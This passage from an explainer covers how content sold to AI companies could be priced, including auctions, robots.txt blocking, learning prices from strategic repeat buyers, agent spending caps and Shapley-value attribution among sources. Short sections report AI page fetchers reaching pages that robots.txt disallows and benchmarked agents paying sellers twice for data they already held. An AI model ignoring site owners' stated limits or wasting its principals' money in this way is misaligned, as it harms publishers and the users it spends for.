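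In an example adapted from the paper, a seller has three reviews, of trail shoes, all-round shoes and road shoes. The all-round review is enough to answer questions about all three types, while the trail and road reviews each cover only their own type and all-round shoes. Three AI companies value full coverage at $1.00, $0.75 and $0.60. A common method, the greedy algorithm, goes through the reviews in order and gives each to the company whose reported value would rise the most.

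| First company's bid | Trail review goes to | All-round review goes to | Road review goes to | First company's coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 (honest) | First company | Second company | Third company | Two-thirds |
| $0.70 | Second company | First company | Third company | Full |

The first company wins the trail review if it bids honestly, but the all-round review would then add little to what it already has. If it bids less, it loses the trail review and wins the all-round review, which is better. No payment rule can make honest bidding the best strategy when a lower bid wins better content.

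Han and colleagues' own algorithm has a similar flaw. It first solves an easier problem in which the seller can split each item into fractions, then gives each item to one company at random, using the fractions as probabilities. When a company raises its bid, its coverage never falls in the fractional solution but sometimes falls after the random step.

They fix this with what they call data burning. After the random step, the seller gives each company its items with some probability and otherwise gives it nothing. The seller sets that probability so that the company's average coverage is exactly 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of its coverage in the fractional solution. If the fractional solution gives a company 80% coverage and the random step gives it 78%, it receives its items about 65% of the time and its average coverage is about 51%. A company's fractional coverage never falls as its bid rises,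 so its average coverage never falls either. Suitable payments then make honest bidding best on average over the seller's random draws.

Han and colleagues tested the algorithm with two or three simulated buyers on a small artificial dataset, on 11,314 newsgroup posts and on 50,000 images. It achieved more than 99% of an upper bound on the possible value without burning, and about 63% with burning. Making the auction truthful therefore lost more than a third of the value in these tests, but the 99% figure assumes honest bids, which buyers have no reason to submit without burning.

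These percentages don't include the value lost to exclusivity, because the upper bound assumes that each item has only one buyer. In the five-company example, an exclusive sale delivers 10 of the 27 cents of possible value. It earns the publisher 8 cents, compared with 16 cents from a posted price of 8 cents. The publisher would gain from exclusivity only if it more than doubled what every company is willing to pay.

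A publisher could limit the loss by selling only a head start. For example, it could auction the right to use a news story a day before anyone else, then offer the story to all other companies at a posted price. If being first is worth an extra 3 cents to one company and 2 cents to another, a second-price auction for the head start adds 2 cents to the publisher's revenue. The gain shrinks if the wait makes the story less valuable to everyone else, as it would with breaking news. A head start, like any exclusive sale, has value only if other companies can't take the story in the meantime.

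### When only one company bids

A chatbot draws on a limited number of pages for each question, so space in an answer may be scarce even if articles are not. But the AI company controls that space, so publishers would compete for it by charging less or by paying to appear. AI companies would still have no reason to bid against one another.

Dimitris Beis, an analyst at the trade body IAB Europe, pointed out another difference from advertising in a September 2025 paper. According to PPC Land, he notes that if AI companies bid for content one query at a time, there would typically be only one bidder. When someone asks ChatGPT about running shoes, only OpenAI needs a page to answer that question. A second-price auction with one bidder has no second price, so the bidder pays the floor, or nothing if there is no floor. Random sampling also fails because there are no other bids from which to compute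 a price.

The publisher could pool bids for the same article over weeks or months and use earlier bids to set later prices. But if the same few companies keep bidding, a company's bid today affects what it pays next month, which gives it a reason to bid low.

Even over a longer period, two AI companies may not want the same pages. Archer and colleagues examined a month of crawler traffic at HardwareLuxx, a German technology site. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, made 85% of its requests for short news items, while 73% of requests from OAI-SearchBot, which serves ChatGPT's search feature, were for long reviews. Since OpenAI runs both, two crawlers that fetch the same review don't necessarily represent two bidders.

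When a market has only one or a few buyers, they also tend to pay too little. Dai and colleagues model an AI company that buys training content from many creators. The company finds it profitable to pay less than the price that would produce the best content for society, even though the lower price reduces the quality of what it gets. The most original creators are underpaid the most, because the company prefers content that is representative of what many people produce. Dai and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could bargain for creators as a group. Their model assumes that everyone knows what the content is worth, so it leaves out the private information that truthful auctions are meant to reveal.

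### Taking the page without paying

A company's bid reflects the difference between having a page and going without it. Suppose a page is worth v to a company, and the company still gets it with probability q if it doesn't pay. Paying a price p gives the company a surplus of v − p, and refusing gives it qv on average, so the most it will pay is (1 − q)v. If all five companies in the example have an even chance of getting the article for free, the best posted price falls from 8 to 4 cents and revenue falls from 16 to 8 cents.

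Bids also become harder to interpret. Under a truthful rule, a bid of 5 cents could come from a company that values the article at 5 cents and has no other way to get it, or from one that values it at 10 cents and can copy it for free half the time. Companies that respect the publisher's wishes end up paying more than those that don't.

The threat of a lawsuit raises what a company will pay, but the law is unsettled. Dai and colleagues compare two US rulings from 2025 on training with copyrighted books. In a case against Anthropic, a court found that training on purchased books was fair use, which needs no permission, but using books downloaded from pirate sites was not. In a case against Meta, another court accepted training on pirated books as fair use, but stressed that better evidence from the authors who sued could have changed the result.

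Many publishers state their wishes in robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Most large sites don't use it to block AI companies. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) found that, of 6,368 leading sites with a readable file, 16.8% disallowed GPTBot and 6.7% disallowed OAI-SearchBot. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare's network block AI training and under 1% block search. AI companies can therefore already take pages from most sites for free, with the owner's apparent consent.

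The file is also only a request. Some AI bots are page fetchers, which load a page when a user asks a question. TollBit, a company that monitors AI bots and charges them for access, found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached disallowed pages, according to PPC Land (2026). ChatGPT's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, did so on nearly half of the European sites that named it in the file.

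It is hard to tell whether compliance is improving. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported that 3.3% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in late 2024 and 13.26% did in the second quarter of 2025. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* later reported about 30%. These figures count requests, whereas the 2026 figure counts fetchers and covers only Europe. TollBit also has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work.

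Some of these bypasses are deliberate policy. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person has asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all of its bots follow it.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) defends the idea behind these exceptions. It argues that software acting for a person should have the same access as that person, with limits on how fast it can make requests, and should pay what the person would pay. On this view, an AI system would pay for a page behind a subscription but not for one that anybody can read. But many free pages earn their money from ads. *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's July 2026 announcement by Lee and Becker, treats an ad as a sign that the site's owner wanted a person to see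 the page, which doesn't happen when software reads it instead.

Publishers that want to do more than ask crawlers to stay away can have their servers or networks block them. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and *Time* now block AI bots by default and admit only those they have approved. According to Lee and Becker, Cloudflare has announced a default block for pages with ads that covers page fetchers like ChatGPT-User as well as training crawlers. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so a bot that loses its trusted status there loses access to a lot of content.

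This works poorly against crawlers that collect pages for two purposes. Hobo Web's *Cloudflare’s AI block could shut out Google next week* explains that Googlebot collects pages both for Google's search results and for the AI Overviews above them. A publisher that blocks it disappears from Google Search. Google offers a robots.txt instruction, Google-Extended, that restricts some uses of a site's pages in its Gemini models without affecting search, but the same crawler still fetches the pages.

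Cloudflare dropped a plan to press Google, Apple and Microsoft to split their crawlers. From September 15, it would have blocked Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot on every site that had chosen to block training, unless the owner opted out. Under the arrangement in Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), these sites stay open to the three crawlers and send an instruction not to train on their pages. Google and Apple honor such instructions, according to Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026), and Rijo reports that Microsoft's Bing plans to do so from early 2027. The publisher is again relying on a request, and Google has little reason to bid for pages that its search crawler already collects.

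Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. If revenue falls in proportion to traffic, a site that earns $10,000 a week from ads would lose $700 a week. At Cloudflare's minimum price of $0.001 per page, the site would need 700,000 paid fetches a week to make up the loss.

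## What a purchase at a posted price reveals

A surplus maximizer that wants an article once should buy it whenever it is worth at least the posted price. The buyer can't change the price, so it has nothing to gain by acting as if the article were worth more or less. A posted price is therefore truthful in the strict sense for a one-time buyer.

With posted prices, the seller has the hard task of choosing the right price. An honest bid in a second-price auction gives the operator the bidder's exact value, but a purchase at 5 cents shows only that the article is worth at least 5 cents to the buyer. With the five companies from the earlier example, a publisher that posts 5 cents makes three sales and earns 15 cents, but it can't tell from those sales that a price of 8 cents would earn 16. It can learn this only by trying other prices, and most of them earn less. For example, it would earn 10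 cents at a price of 10 cents and 12 cents at a price of 3 cents.

Pay per crawl could avoid this problem in theory. Cloudflare charges a crawler the posted price, not its stated maximum, so a one-time buyer could safely state its true value as the maximum. A publisher that saw these maximums could learn those values directly. But the crawler's operator can instead agree to the exact posted price, which reveals much less, and an operator that expects to return has good reason to do so.

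### How the LM Tree learns

Archer and colleagues built a pricing agent, the LM Tree, that learns only from purchases and refusals. It starts with a few broad categories of articles, such as news items and reviews, and handles each one as follows:

1. It offers articles from the category at several prices, spaced by equal ratios around a starting price. For each price, it multiplies the price by the share of requests that end in a purchase. If 60% of buyers accept 5 cents and 20% accept 20 cents, the prices earn 3 and 4 cents per request, so 20 cents is better.
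2. It collects some articles that sold at the higher prices and some that sold at the lower ones. A large language model reads both groups and proposes a feature that tells them apart.
3. A second model checks every article in the category for this feature, and the agent divides the category in two.
4. The agent tests prices again in each half, starting from the price it found for the whole. It keeps the division only if the two halves end up with different prices.

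The agent then repeats the process within each half, up to a set depth. Once it has finished, it can price an article by looking up the stored features, without calling a language model.

The evidence for the second step is noisy. An article that sold at a low price might also have sold at a high one if the agent had tried charging more, so the "low" group contains some valuable articles. The language model searches for a feature that is more common in one group than in the other.

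### The test on 8,939 articles

Archer and colleagues tested the agent on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology site, simulating nine requests for each article. The agent learned its prices on 7,210 of the articles, and the researchers applied those prices to the other 1,729. They compared the agent with three simpler policies.

| Policy | Prices for news items | Prices for reviews | Test revenue |
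| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One price for everything | $0.055 | $0.055 | $160 |
| One price for each of two formats | $0.028 | $0.263 | $179 |
| One price for each of eight editorial categories | $0.028 | $0.030 to $0.263 | $189 |
| LM Tree | $0.019 and $0.023 | $0.081 and $0.148 | $264 |

Prices set by the LM Tree earned 65% more than a single price for all content and 40% more than prices based on the site's own eight categories. The prices were higher for reviews that mention high-end graphics cards and for news about products worth at least $1,000.

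Part of the LM Tree's extra revenue may come from searching for prices a second time rather than from the language model. All four of its prices are below the price that the two-format policy chose for the same kind of article. If revenue rises to a single peak as the price goes up, the best price for a group must lie between the best prices for its two halves. The two-format prices were therefore probably too high.

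A bigger problem is that HardwareLuxx didn't charge crawlers, so Archer and colleagues had to assume what each article was worth. They counted how often AI crawlers had viewed it in a 30-day period and multiplied the count by $0.004, a figure they chose so that the median article would be worth 2 cents. If they had chosen $0.008, all the revenues in the table would have roughly doubled, so only the percentages are meaningful.

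Even the percentages depend on whether views reflect value. The views were free, so each shows only that the page was worth the trouble of fetching. A crawler may return to a page many times because its operator stores copies badly. Archer and colleagues reply that crawlers probably make more visits to pages their operators would pay more for. They also argue that even if this is wrong, the data suit the test, because values differ widely within each category in ways the text can predict. That is a fair defense of the method, since the test shows that the LM Tree can find such differences where they exist. But we don't know whether they exist in what AI companies would actually pay.

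The simulated buyers were also honest, in that they accepted any price at or below their value for each request without considering how this would affect later prices. If every buyer had instead accepted only prices below half its value, the agent would have received the same responses as if the $0.004 had been halved. The LM Tree would then have earned about $132, less than a single price earned from honest buyers.

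### Refusing now to pay less later

A hypothetical example shows why a repeat buyer might do this. An AI company values access to a site at 10 on each of two visits. The publisher charges 6 on the first visit. If the company buys, the publisher concludes that the price was too low and charges 9 on the second. If the company refuses, the publisher charges 3 on the second.

| First visit | Second visit | Company's surplus | Publisher's revenue |
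| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buys at 6 | Buys at 9 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 15 |
| Refuses 6 | Buys at 3 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 3 |

The company does better by refusing a price that is well below its value. Whether it should depends on how patient it is. Let δ be the discount factor, which is what a surplus of 1 on the second visit is worth to the company on the first. Buying both times is worth 4 + δ and refusing first is worth 7δ, so refusal pays if

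7δ > 4 + δ, or δ > 2/3.

The publisher is wrong to conclude from the refusal that the company values access at less than 6, because the company may be waiting for the price to fall to 3. If δ = 2/3, a company that buys at 6 must value access at 12 or more, since at any lower value it would do better to wait. The publisher therefore needs to know how patient the buyer is to interpret either a refusal or a purchase.

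More visits make the problem worse. If there is a third visit at the same price as the second, the buyer is better off refusing on the first visit whenever δ is above about 0.46.

The publisher could avoid all this by committing to a price of 6 on every visit. As Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed point out in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013), the buyer then does best by accepting or refusing honestly, since its decisions no longer affect future prices. The publisher would earn 12 over two visits. But it would have to know in advance that 6 is a good price, which is what it was trying to learn.

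### How sellers can learn from repeat buyers

Amin and colleagues measure the damage by what they call strategic regret. This is the difference between what the seller earns from a buyer that responds cleverly to its pricing rule and what it would earn from an honest buyer at the best fixed price. They prove that if the buyer doesn't discount the future at all, any learning rule can lose an amount that grows in proportion to the number of sales. With an impatient buyer, the seller can do much better. Researchers have proposed several ways:

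- Cut the price slowly. The seller starts high, lowers the price by a small percentage after each refusal and keeps it fixed after the first purchase. The buyer has to give up many purchases to get a much lower price. With 10,000 rounds, the cut that Amin and colleagues recommend is about 1% per refusal.
- Separate testing from selling. The seller tries each price for a set number of rounds, then charges the best one for the rest of the period. The buyer has no reason to lie in the later rounds, and a longer test makes lying in the earlier ones more expensive.
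- Repeat a refused price. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, have the seller offer the same price for several more rounds before lowering it. The seller can then search for the price quickly without inviting lies.
- Learn from a secret sample. Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, have buyers submit sealed bids, but the seller learns from only some of the rounds and doesn't reveal which. It also posts a random price now and then, so that a false bid risks an immediate loss.

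Repeating the price helps in the constructed case. Suppose there are three visits and the price drops from 6 to 3 only after two refusals in a row. The company now has to give up two purchases to make one at 3, which is worthwhile only if δ is above about 0.90.

All of these methods work only if the buyer discounts the future, and AI companies may discount it very little from one fetch to the next. Archer and colleagues recorded 168,370 requests from OpenAI's GPTBot to HardwareLuxx in 30 days, or about 5,600 a day. A company that fetches pages this often loses almost nothing by refusing to buy a few. Breaking news is an exception, because a story may be worthless by the time its price has dropped.

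Buyers would have less reason to manipulate the price if many of them shared the benefit. Cloudflare doesn't let a publisher charge different crawlers different prices, so a company that refuses to pay in order to lower the price also lowers it for its rivals. Amin and colleagues note that the problem disappears if every buyer is new and prices depend only on earlier buyers. HardwareLuxx is far from meeting that condition, since Huawei's and OpenAI's crawlers made 97% of the roughly 702,000 requests from the five AI crawlers in the study.

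Buyers can also lie about who they are. AWS lets site owners vary the price by category of bot, which gives a bot a reason to pose as one that is charged less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a 2024 model in which buyers distort the information that a seller uses to set their prices. A seller that trusts these reports keeps charging too little, and more data doesn't help, because the new data are distorted too. The seller can fix this by ignoring the reports in some rounds, so that buyers have no reason to lie in those rounds. *SALE* (2026) extends this to sellers that don't know how much it costs buyers to lie, by matching the same buyer's reports across both kinds of round.

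Matching works only if the seller can recognize a returning buyer. Pay per crawl allows this because crawlers sign their requests. But Cloudflare is also testing a broader product, the Monetization Gateway, which was in closed beta in October 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). A buyer there needs no account or earlier relationship with the seller, although the seller can require it to identify itself (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). An anonymous buyer can still push the price down by refusing, and the publisher can't tell that all the refusals came from the same company.

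There is no public evidence of AI companies refusing content strategically. Amin and colleagues cite evidence of strategic behavior by search advertisers, but the content market may be too new for this. For now, most refusals probably come from crawlers that have no means of paying. In *I Made My Website Charge AI Crawlers with HTTP 402*, the owner of a small website, bykamo, reports asking AI crawlers for one cent per article and counting 5,811 visits and 5 payments in 30 days. A pricing agent that treated such refusals as a sign of low value would cut the price toward zero and still sell almost nothing.

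### Paying more than an article is worth

Even a purchase by a one-time buyer can mislead the publisher if the buyer has a return target. As with ads, a value maximizer can pay more for something than it is worth if it gets a bargain on something else. In another constructed case, an AI company has a return target of 1, so the total value of its purchases must be at least its total spending. It can buy article A from one publisher and article B from another.

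| | Worth to the company | Price at first | Price later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article A | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Article B | 3 | 7 | 7 |

At first the company buys both, because together they are worth 13 and cost 11. B's publisher sees a sale at 7 and might conclude that the article is worth at least 7 to the company. It is worth only 3, so a surplus maximizer would not have bought it at that price.

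Then A's publisher raises its price to 7. The two articles would now cost 14 together, which breaks the target, so the company keeps A and drops B. B's publisher loses a sale because the price of an unrelated article on another site went up, even though B, its price and the company's opinion of it haven't changed.

The highest price at which B sells is its own value plus whatever the company has left over from A:

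highest price for B = 3 + (10 − price of A).

This was 9 at first and is now 6. B's publisher could win the sale back by cutting its price to 6, but it can't know this because it can't see A's price or the company's target. If A and B stand for types of article that the company buys repeatedly, the change is less abrupt. The company saves 3 on each A and loses 4 on each B, so it can still buy B three times out of four. To B's publisher, the article would seem to have become a little less popular.

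*Learning to Price against a Budget and ROI Constrained Buyer* (Golrezaei, Jaillet and colleagues, 2021) studies a simpler version of this problem with one seller. The buyer has a return target and a budget, both of which apply on average over many purchases. The seller knows neither and sees only whether the buyer accepts. At any fixed price, the buyer's best strategy is to accept every item whose value to them is above some cutoff, which can be lower than the price.

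For example, suppose articles are worth 10, 6 or 2 to the buyer, each equally often, and the buyer has a return target of 1 and can spend 5 per article on offer. At a price of 5, it buys everything, including the articles worth 2. Between 5 and about 8.2, it buys fewer articles as the price rises but still spends its whole budget. At 9, the return target limits how many articles it can buy. It takes every article worth 10 and a third of those worth 6, and the seller's revenue falls from 5 to 4 per article on offer.

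Golrezaei and colleagues prove that revenue generally follows this pattern, rising with the price, then staying flat, then falling. A seller can therefore search for the best price by comparing revenue at different prices, without working out what any article is worth to the buyer. However, their model has only one seller. When the buyer also shops elsewhere, as in the case of A and B, another publisher can change the seller's best price while the seller is still searching for it.

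If a buyer's return target applies to each purchase separately, a purchase reveals that the buyer values the good at no less than the price times the target. With a target of 2, a company that pays 7 for an article must value it at 14 or more. *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (2026) works out the best pricing for a single such buyer when the seller knows the target but not the value. An ordinary posted price earns the most if the target is 1. If the target is higher, the seller should charge more for each additional unit, but this assumes that the good can be sold in varying quantities.

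### What limits AI agents have when they buy content

When it introduced pay per crawl in July 2025, Cloudflare imagined a user asking a research agent to summarize the latest cancer research and giving it a budget to spend on good sources. Products that let agents pay now exist, and the limits they offer are mostly caps on spending:

- In pay per crawl, the operator can cap the price of each request but has to keep track of its total spending itself, and Cloudflare recommends that it save a record of every charge.
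- In AWS's payment service for agents, each session has a maximum amount and an expiry time. The service rejects any payment that would go over the limit, according to The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*. One early customer uses it to let agents read paywalled pages.
- PolicyLayer, a company that sells spending controls for agents, advertises budgets for each website, caps for each article and a check for duplicate purchases in its *Glossary*.

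None of these is a return target, and there is no public evidence that any AI company or agent uses one to buy content. This may be because a return target requires a measure of value. An advertiser can count sales, but there is no agreed way to measure how much one article added to an answer.

Research on the subject also works with budgets. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents get a fixed number of searches and page visits instead of money. In *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues assign each source 0, 1 or 4 points, depending on how hard it is to access, and limit the total. *Paying to Know* (2026) comes closest to classical theory. It proposes that shopping agents buy the most cost-effective piece of information first and stop when the next one is worth less than its price, as a surplus maximizer would.

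A budget, like a return target, can make one publisher's sales depend on another's price. If the company in the constructed case has a budget of 11 instead of a return target, and no other use for the money, it buys A and B at first and drops B when A's price rises to 7. The case may therefore matter in practice even if nobody uses return targets, depending on whether agents treat their budgets as money to spend or as money to save where they can.

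So far they don't seem to do either consistently. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 tasks that required an expensive research tool. The model used it in 0% of cases with a tight budget and 2.6% with a loose one, although the loose budget was about twice what the task required. Gemini made the opposite mistake. On tasks it could solve with cheap evidence, its use of the expensive tool rose from 1.4% to 19.4% when it had more to spend.

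Wu and colleagues had more success with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. On one set of general-knowledge questions, it scored better than every fixed rule for choosing sources while spending an average of 0.5 of the 20 points allowed per question. Results with other models and questions were less consistent.

Agents also buy things that are worth nothing to them. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models real money to buy financial data, partly from simulated sellers that tried to cheat them. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the service the agents used, and each model had only one scored attempt at each task. But the results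 show that an agent can pay more for something than it is worth to the agent, for reasons unrelated to strategy or targets.

The same study suggests that some agents have little reason to consider price. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 on data per research question, while running the model cost $2.20. If every seller had doubled its prices and the agent had bought the same data, the total cost of an answer would have risen by 0.3%. For GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model to run, data made up about 42% of the cost. A publisher that sells to both would learn more about its price from Luna's decisions than from Fable's, provided it could tell the two apart.

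## Dividing a payment among the sources of an answer

Posted prices and auctions are ways of finding out what a page is worth to an AI company. Publishers also have private information, because each knows the lowest payment it would accept for letting an AI system use its page. Sending the page costs almost nothing, but the publisher may lose visits, subscribers or a better licensing deal, and economists would count these losses as part of its cost. An answer also tends to draw on several pages, so the AI company needs a rule for dividing one payment among their publishers.

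### Two sources for one fact

In a hypothetical case, two sources hold the same fact. One would supply it for 2 cents and the other for 5. The AI company can run a reverse second-price auction, in which each source bids the payment it wants, and the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. If both bid honestly, the cheaper source wins and receives 5 cents, a surplus of 3 cents.

Honest bids are best for the same reason as in an ordinary second-price auction. The cheaper source would still receive 5 cents if it asked for 1 or 4, but it would lose the sale if it asked for 6. The other source could win only by asking for less than 2 cents, and would then receive 2 cents for something that costs it 5.

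*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes an auction of this kind for a neighboring market, in which companies compete to answer users' queries with their language models. In the paper's example, one provider charges $0.06 per token (a word or part of a word) that costs it $0.01, and another charges $0.07 for a token that costs it $0.04. With price competition, the user could pay as little as $0.04. Experiments with Llama and Qwen models suggest that users may pay less than they would under fixed prices when providers' costs are close. They may pay more when one provider is much cheaper to run than its nearest rival, because the winner receives a payment equal to the rival's cost.

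### Two sources that need each other

Now suppose an answer needs two different facts, and each fact has only one source. Both facts together are worth 10 cents to the AI company, either one alone is worth nothing, and the sources' costs are 2 and 3 cents.

The VCG mechanism, which charges advertisers for the harm they do to one another, has a counterpart for sellers. It pays each source the highest cost at which the company would still want to use that source. Since the answer is worth 10 cents and the other source costs 3, the company would want the 2-cent source at any cost up to 7 cents, so that source receives 7. By the same reasoning, the 3-cent source receives 8. Both sources do best by reporting their costs honestly, but the company pays 15 cents in total, which is more than the answer is worth.

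The overpayment grows with the number of sources. If n sources are all necessary, the answer is worth V and the costs add up to C, then each source receives V minus the other sources' costs. Together they receive

nV − (n − 1)C,

which exceeds the value of the answer by (n − 1)(V − C). With five sources and a total cost of 5 cents, the company would pay 30 cents for the 10-cent answer.

An alternative source limits each payment but not the total. In an example adapted from *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (2009), which deals with routes through a network, one page tells a whole story at a cost of 1 cent, and ten other pages each tell a tenth of it at no cost. VCG selects the ten pages and pays each of them 1 cent, because each could have asked for that much before the single page became the better choice. The company therefore pays 10 cents for a story that the single page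 could have supplied for 1 cent. According to *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover*, any truthful auction for a route with n sellers, not only VCG, can end up paying n/2 times the cost of the alternative.

The usual response is to fix a budget in advance. Singer introduced this approach in 2010, and researchers have since found truthful auctions that stay within a budget and still obtain a constant fraction of the best possible value, as *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (2025) recounts. But the guarantees it lists are for goods whose values add up or have diminishing returns, where a source adds less when the buyer already has others. They don't cover two facts that are worthless apart but valuable together, because each adds more when the buyer already has the other.

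Duplicates and complements cause opposite problems because VCG measures each source's contribution by what the company would lose without it. If one of two duplicates disappears, the answer is still complete, so neither source seems to add anything. Two publishers willing to supply the same fact for free would therefore be paid nothing, even if the fact is worth 10 cents. With complements, losing either source means losing the whole answer, so each seems to add the full 10 cents and their contributions total 20 cents.

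### The Shapley value

An attribution rule is a formula for dividing the payment for an answer among its sources. A simple rule, leave-one-out, credits each source with how much worse the answer becomes without it. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), a proposal for trading data used in predictions, rejects this rule because two sellers with identical data would both get zero. It starts instead from the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953.

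Imagine the sources arriving one at a time, and note how much each one adds to the value of the answer when it arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average added contribution over all orders in which the sources could arrive:

φᵢ = average of [v(earlier sources and i) − v(earlier sources)],

where v is the value of the answer that a set of sources can support. With two duplicates, whichever arrives first adds 10 cents and the other adds nothing, so each averages 5. With two complements, whichever arrives second adds 10 cents, so each again averages 5.

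Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list the four axioms that together single out this rule:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total value.
- Symmetry: two sources that would add the same amount to every set of other sources get equal shares.
- Null player: a source that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: a source's share of two values taken together is the sum of its shares of each.

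The Shapley value's efficiency property rules out both the zero payments and the overpayment, but the Shapley value doesn't account for costs. An equal split of 10 cents works if the two necessary sources have costs of 2 and 3 cents. If their costs were 6 and 1 cents, the answer would still be worth producing, but the first source would refuse 5 cents and the company would get no answer. Under VCG, the trade would happen, but someone outside it would have to cover the deficit, as in other trades where both sides have private information.

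### MaxShapley

An exact calculation has to include every possible set of sources. Six sources form 64 sets, and 20 form more than a million. The calculation is impractical if a language model has to write and grade a new answer for each set.

Patel and colleagues' algorithm, MaxShapley, uses a simpler measure of value:

1. A language model breaks the finished answer into key points.
2. The model scores how well each source supports each key point.
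3. For each key point, the value of a set of sources is the highest score in the set.
4. The algorithm computes every source's Shapley value for each key point and adds up the results, weighted by the importance of the points.

Suppose an answer has one key point, and two sources support it with scores of 0.4 and 1.0. If the weaker source arrives first, it adds 0.4 and the stronger one adds 0.6. If the stronger source arrives first, it adds 1.0 and the weaker one adds nothing. The averages are 0.2 and 0.8. MaxShapley finds them without going through the orders. Both sources cover the stretch from 0 to 0.4, so they split it, and the stronger source gets the stretch from 0.4 to 1.0 to itself. With m sources sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the source in position r receives

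(v₁ − 0)/m + (v₂ − v₁)/(m − 1) + … + (vᵣ − vᵣ₋₁)/(m − r + 1).

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three standard collections. Each question had six candidate sources, which two people had labeled as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers measured accuracy by the Jaccard index, the number of sources that both the algorithm and the people selected divided by the number that either selected. On the MuSiQue collection, with the small model GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley scored 0.88 and used 5.4% of the tokens the exact calculation needed. KernelSHAP, an established approximation, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar accuracy.

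The Jaccard index measures whether the algorithm finds the right sources, but payments also depend on the size of each share, for which the evidence is weaker. The ranking of sources agreed strongly with the exact calculation on two collections and moderately on the third. The exact calculation is itself unreliable. In one case, the grading model gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that a human reader would consider equivalent. Accuracy also depends on the order of the sources. In a test with 30 questions, it was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random, so Patel and colleagues shuffle the sources before each call to the model.

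MaxShapley gives no extra credit when a second source confirms the first, so two sources that fully support a key point get 0.5 each. Patel and colleagues show how to change this by letting each additional source increase the total. If the second source adds half as much as the first, the total is 1.5 and each source gets 0.75. They warn that this is misleading when the second source is a copy of the first.

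### A marketplace for facts

MaxShapley divides credit among the pages that an AI system retrieved, but other publishers may have reported the same facts earlier. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, a working paper from October 2026, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues propose a marketplace that takes those publishers into account. A language model breaks every news article into blocks, each a separate fact or piece of commentary. Blocks with the same content from different publishers become one index entry, which lists the publishers and their publication times. The AI system writes its answer from these blocks and cites the ones it uses, and the marketplace looks up which publishers to pay.

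Mobius and colleagues compare three rules for dividing the payment:

- Equal sharing: all publishers of a block split the payment for it equally.
- First publication: the earliest publisher of a block gets the whole payment for it.
- Completer: an incomplete answer counts as worthless, and each publisher gets its Shapley value on that assumption.

In a hypothetical example, an answer worth 12 cents cites two blocks. Publisher A reported the first block, publisher B reported it later, and only publisher C reported the second.

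| Rule | A receives | B receives | C receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal sharing | 3 cents | 3 cents | 6 cents |
| First publication | 6 cents | 0 | 6 cents |
| Completer | 2 cents | 2 cents | 8 cents |

All three rules are Shapley values, but each is based on a different way of valuing a set of publishers. Under equal sharing, each block has its own value, which any of its publishers can supply. Under first publication, a block counts only if its earliest publisher is in the set. Under the completer rule, C does well because no answer is complete without C, whereas A and B can replace each other. The four axioms therefore don't determine who should get the money, which depends on whether the marketplace wants to reward having a fact, being first with it or being the only one to have it.

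To see how much the choice matters, Mobius and colleagues sampled queries about the war between Iran and the United States that people had typed into a major search engine during one hour on June 28, 2026. They obtained answers with citations for 1,974 queries. The articles came from 1,375 publishers. The researchers classed 137 of these as premium, meaning established outlets with large newsgathering operations.

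| | Retrieved pages only | Full index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of publishers per cited block | 1.23 | 22.4 |
| Cited blocks with a single publisher | 86.2% | 27.2% |
| Premium publishers' share, equal sharing | 53.8% | 41.9% |
| Premium publishers' share, first publication | 53.4% to 54.1% | 46.3% to 49.6% |

If the marketplace looks only at the pages retrieved for each query, most facts seem to have one source, so the rules produce almost the same payments. The choice of rule makes a difference only when the marketplace uses the full index, which shows how many other publishers carried the same facts. The ranges for first publication come from different ways of treating missing publication times.

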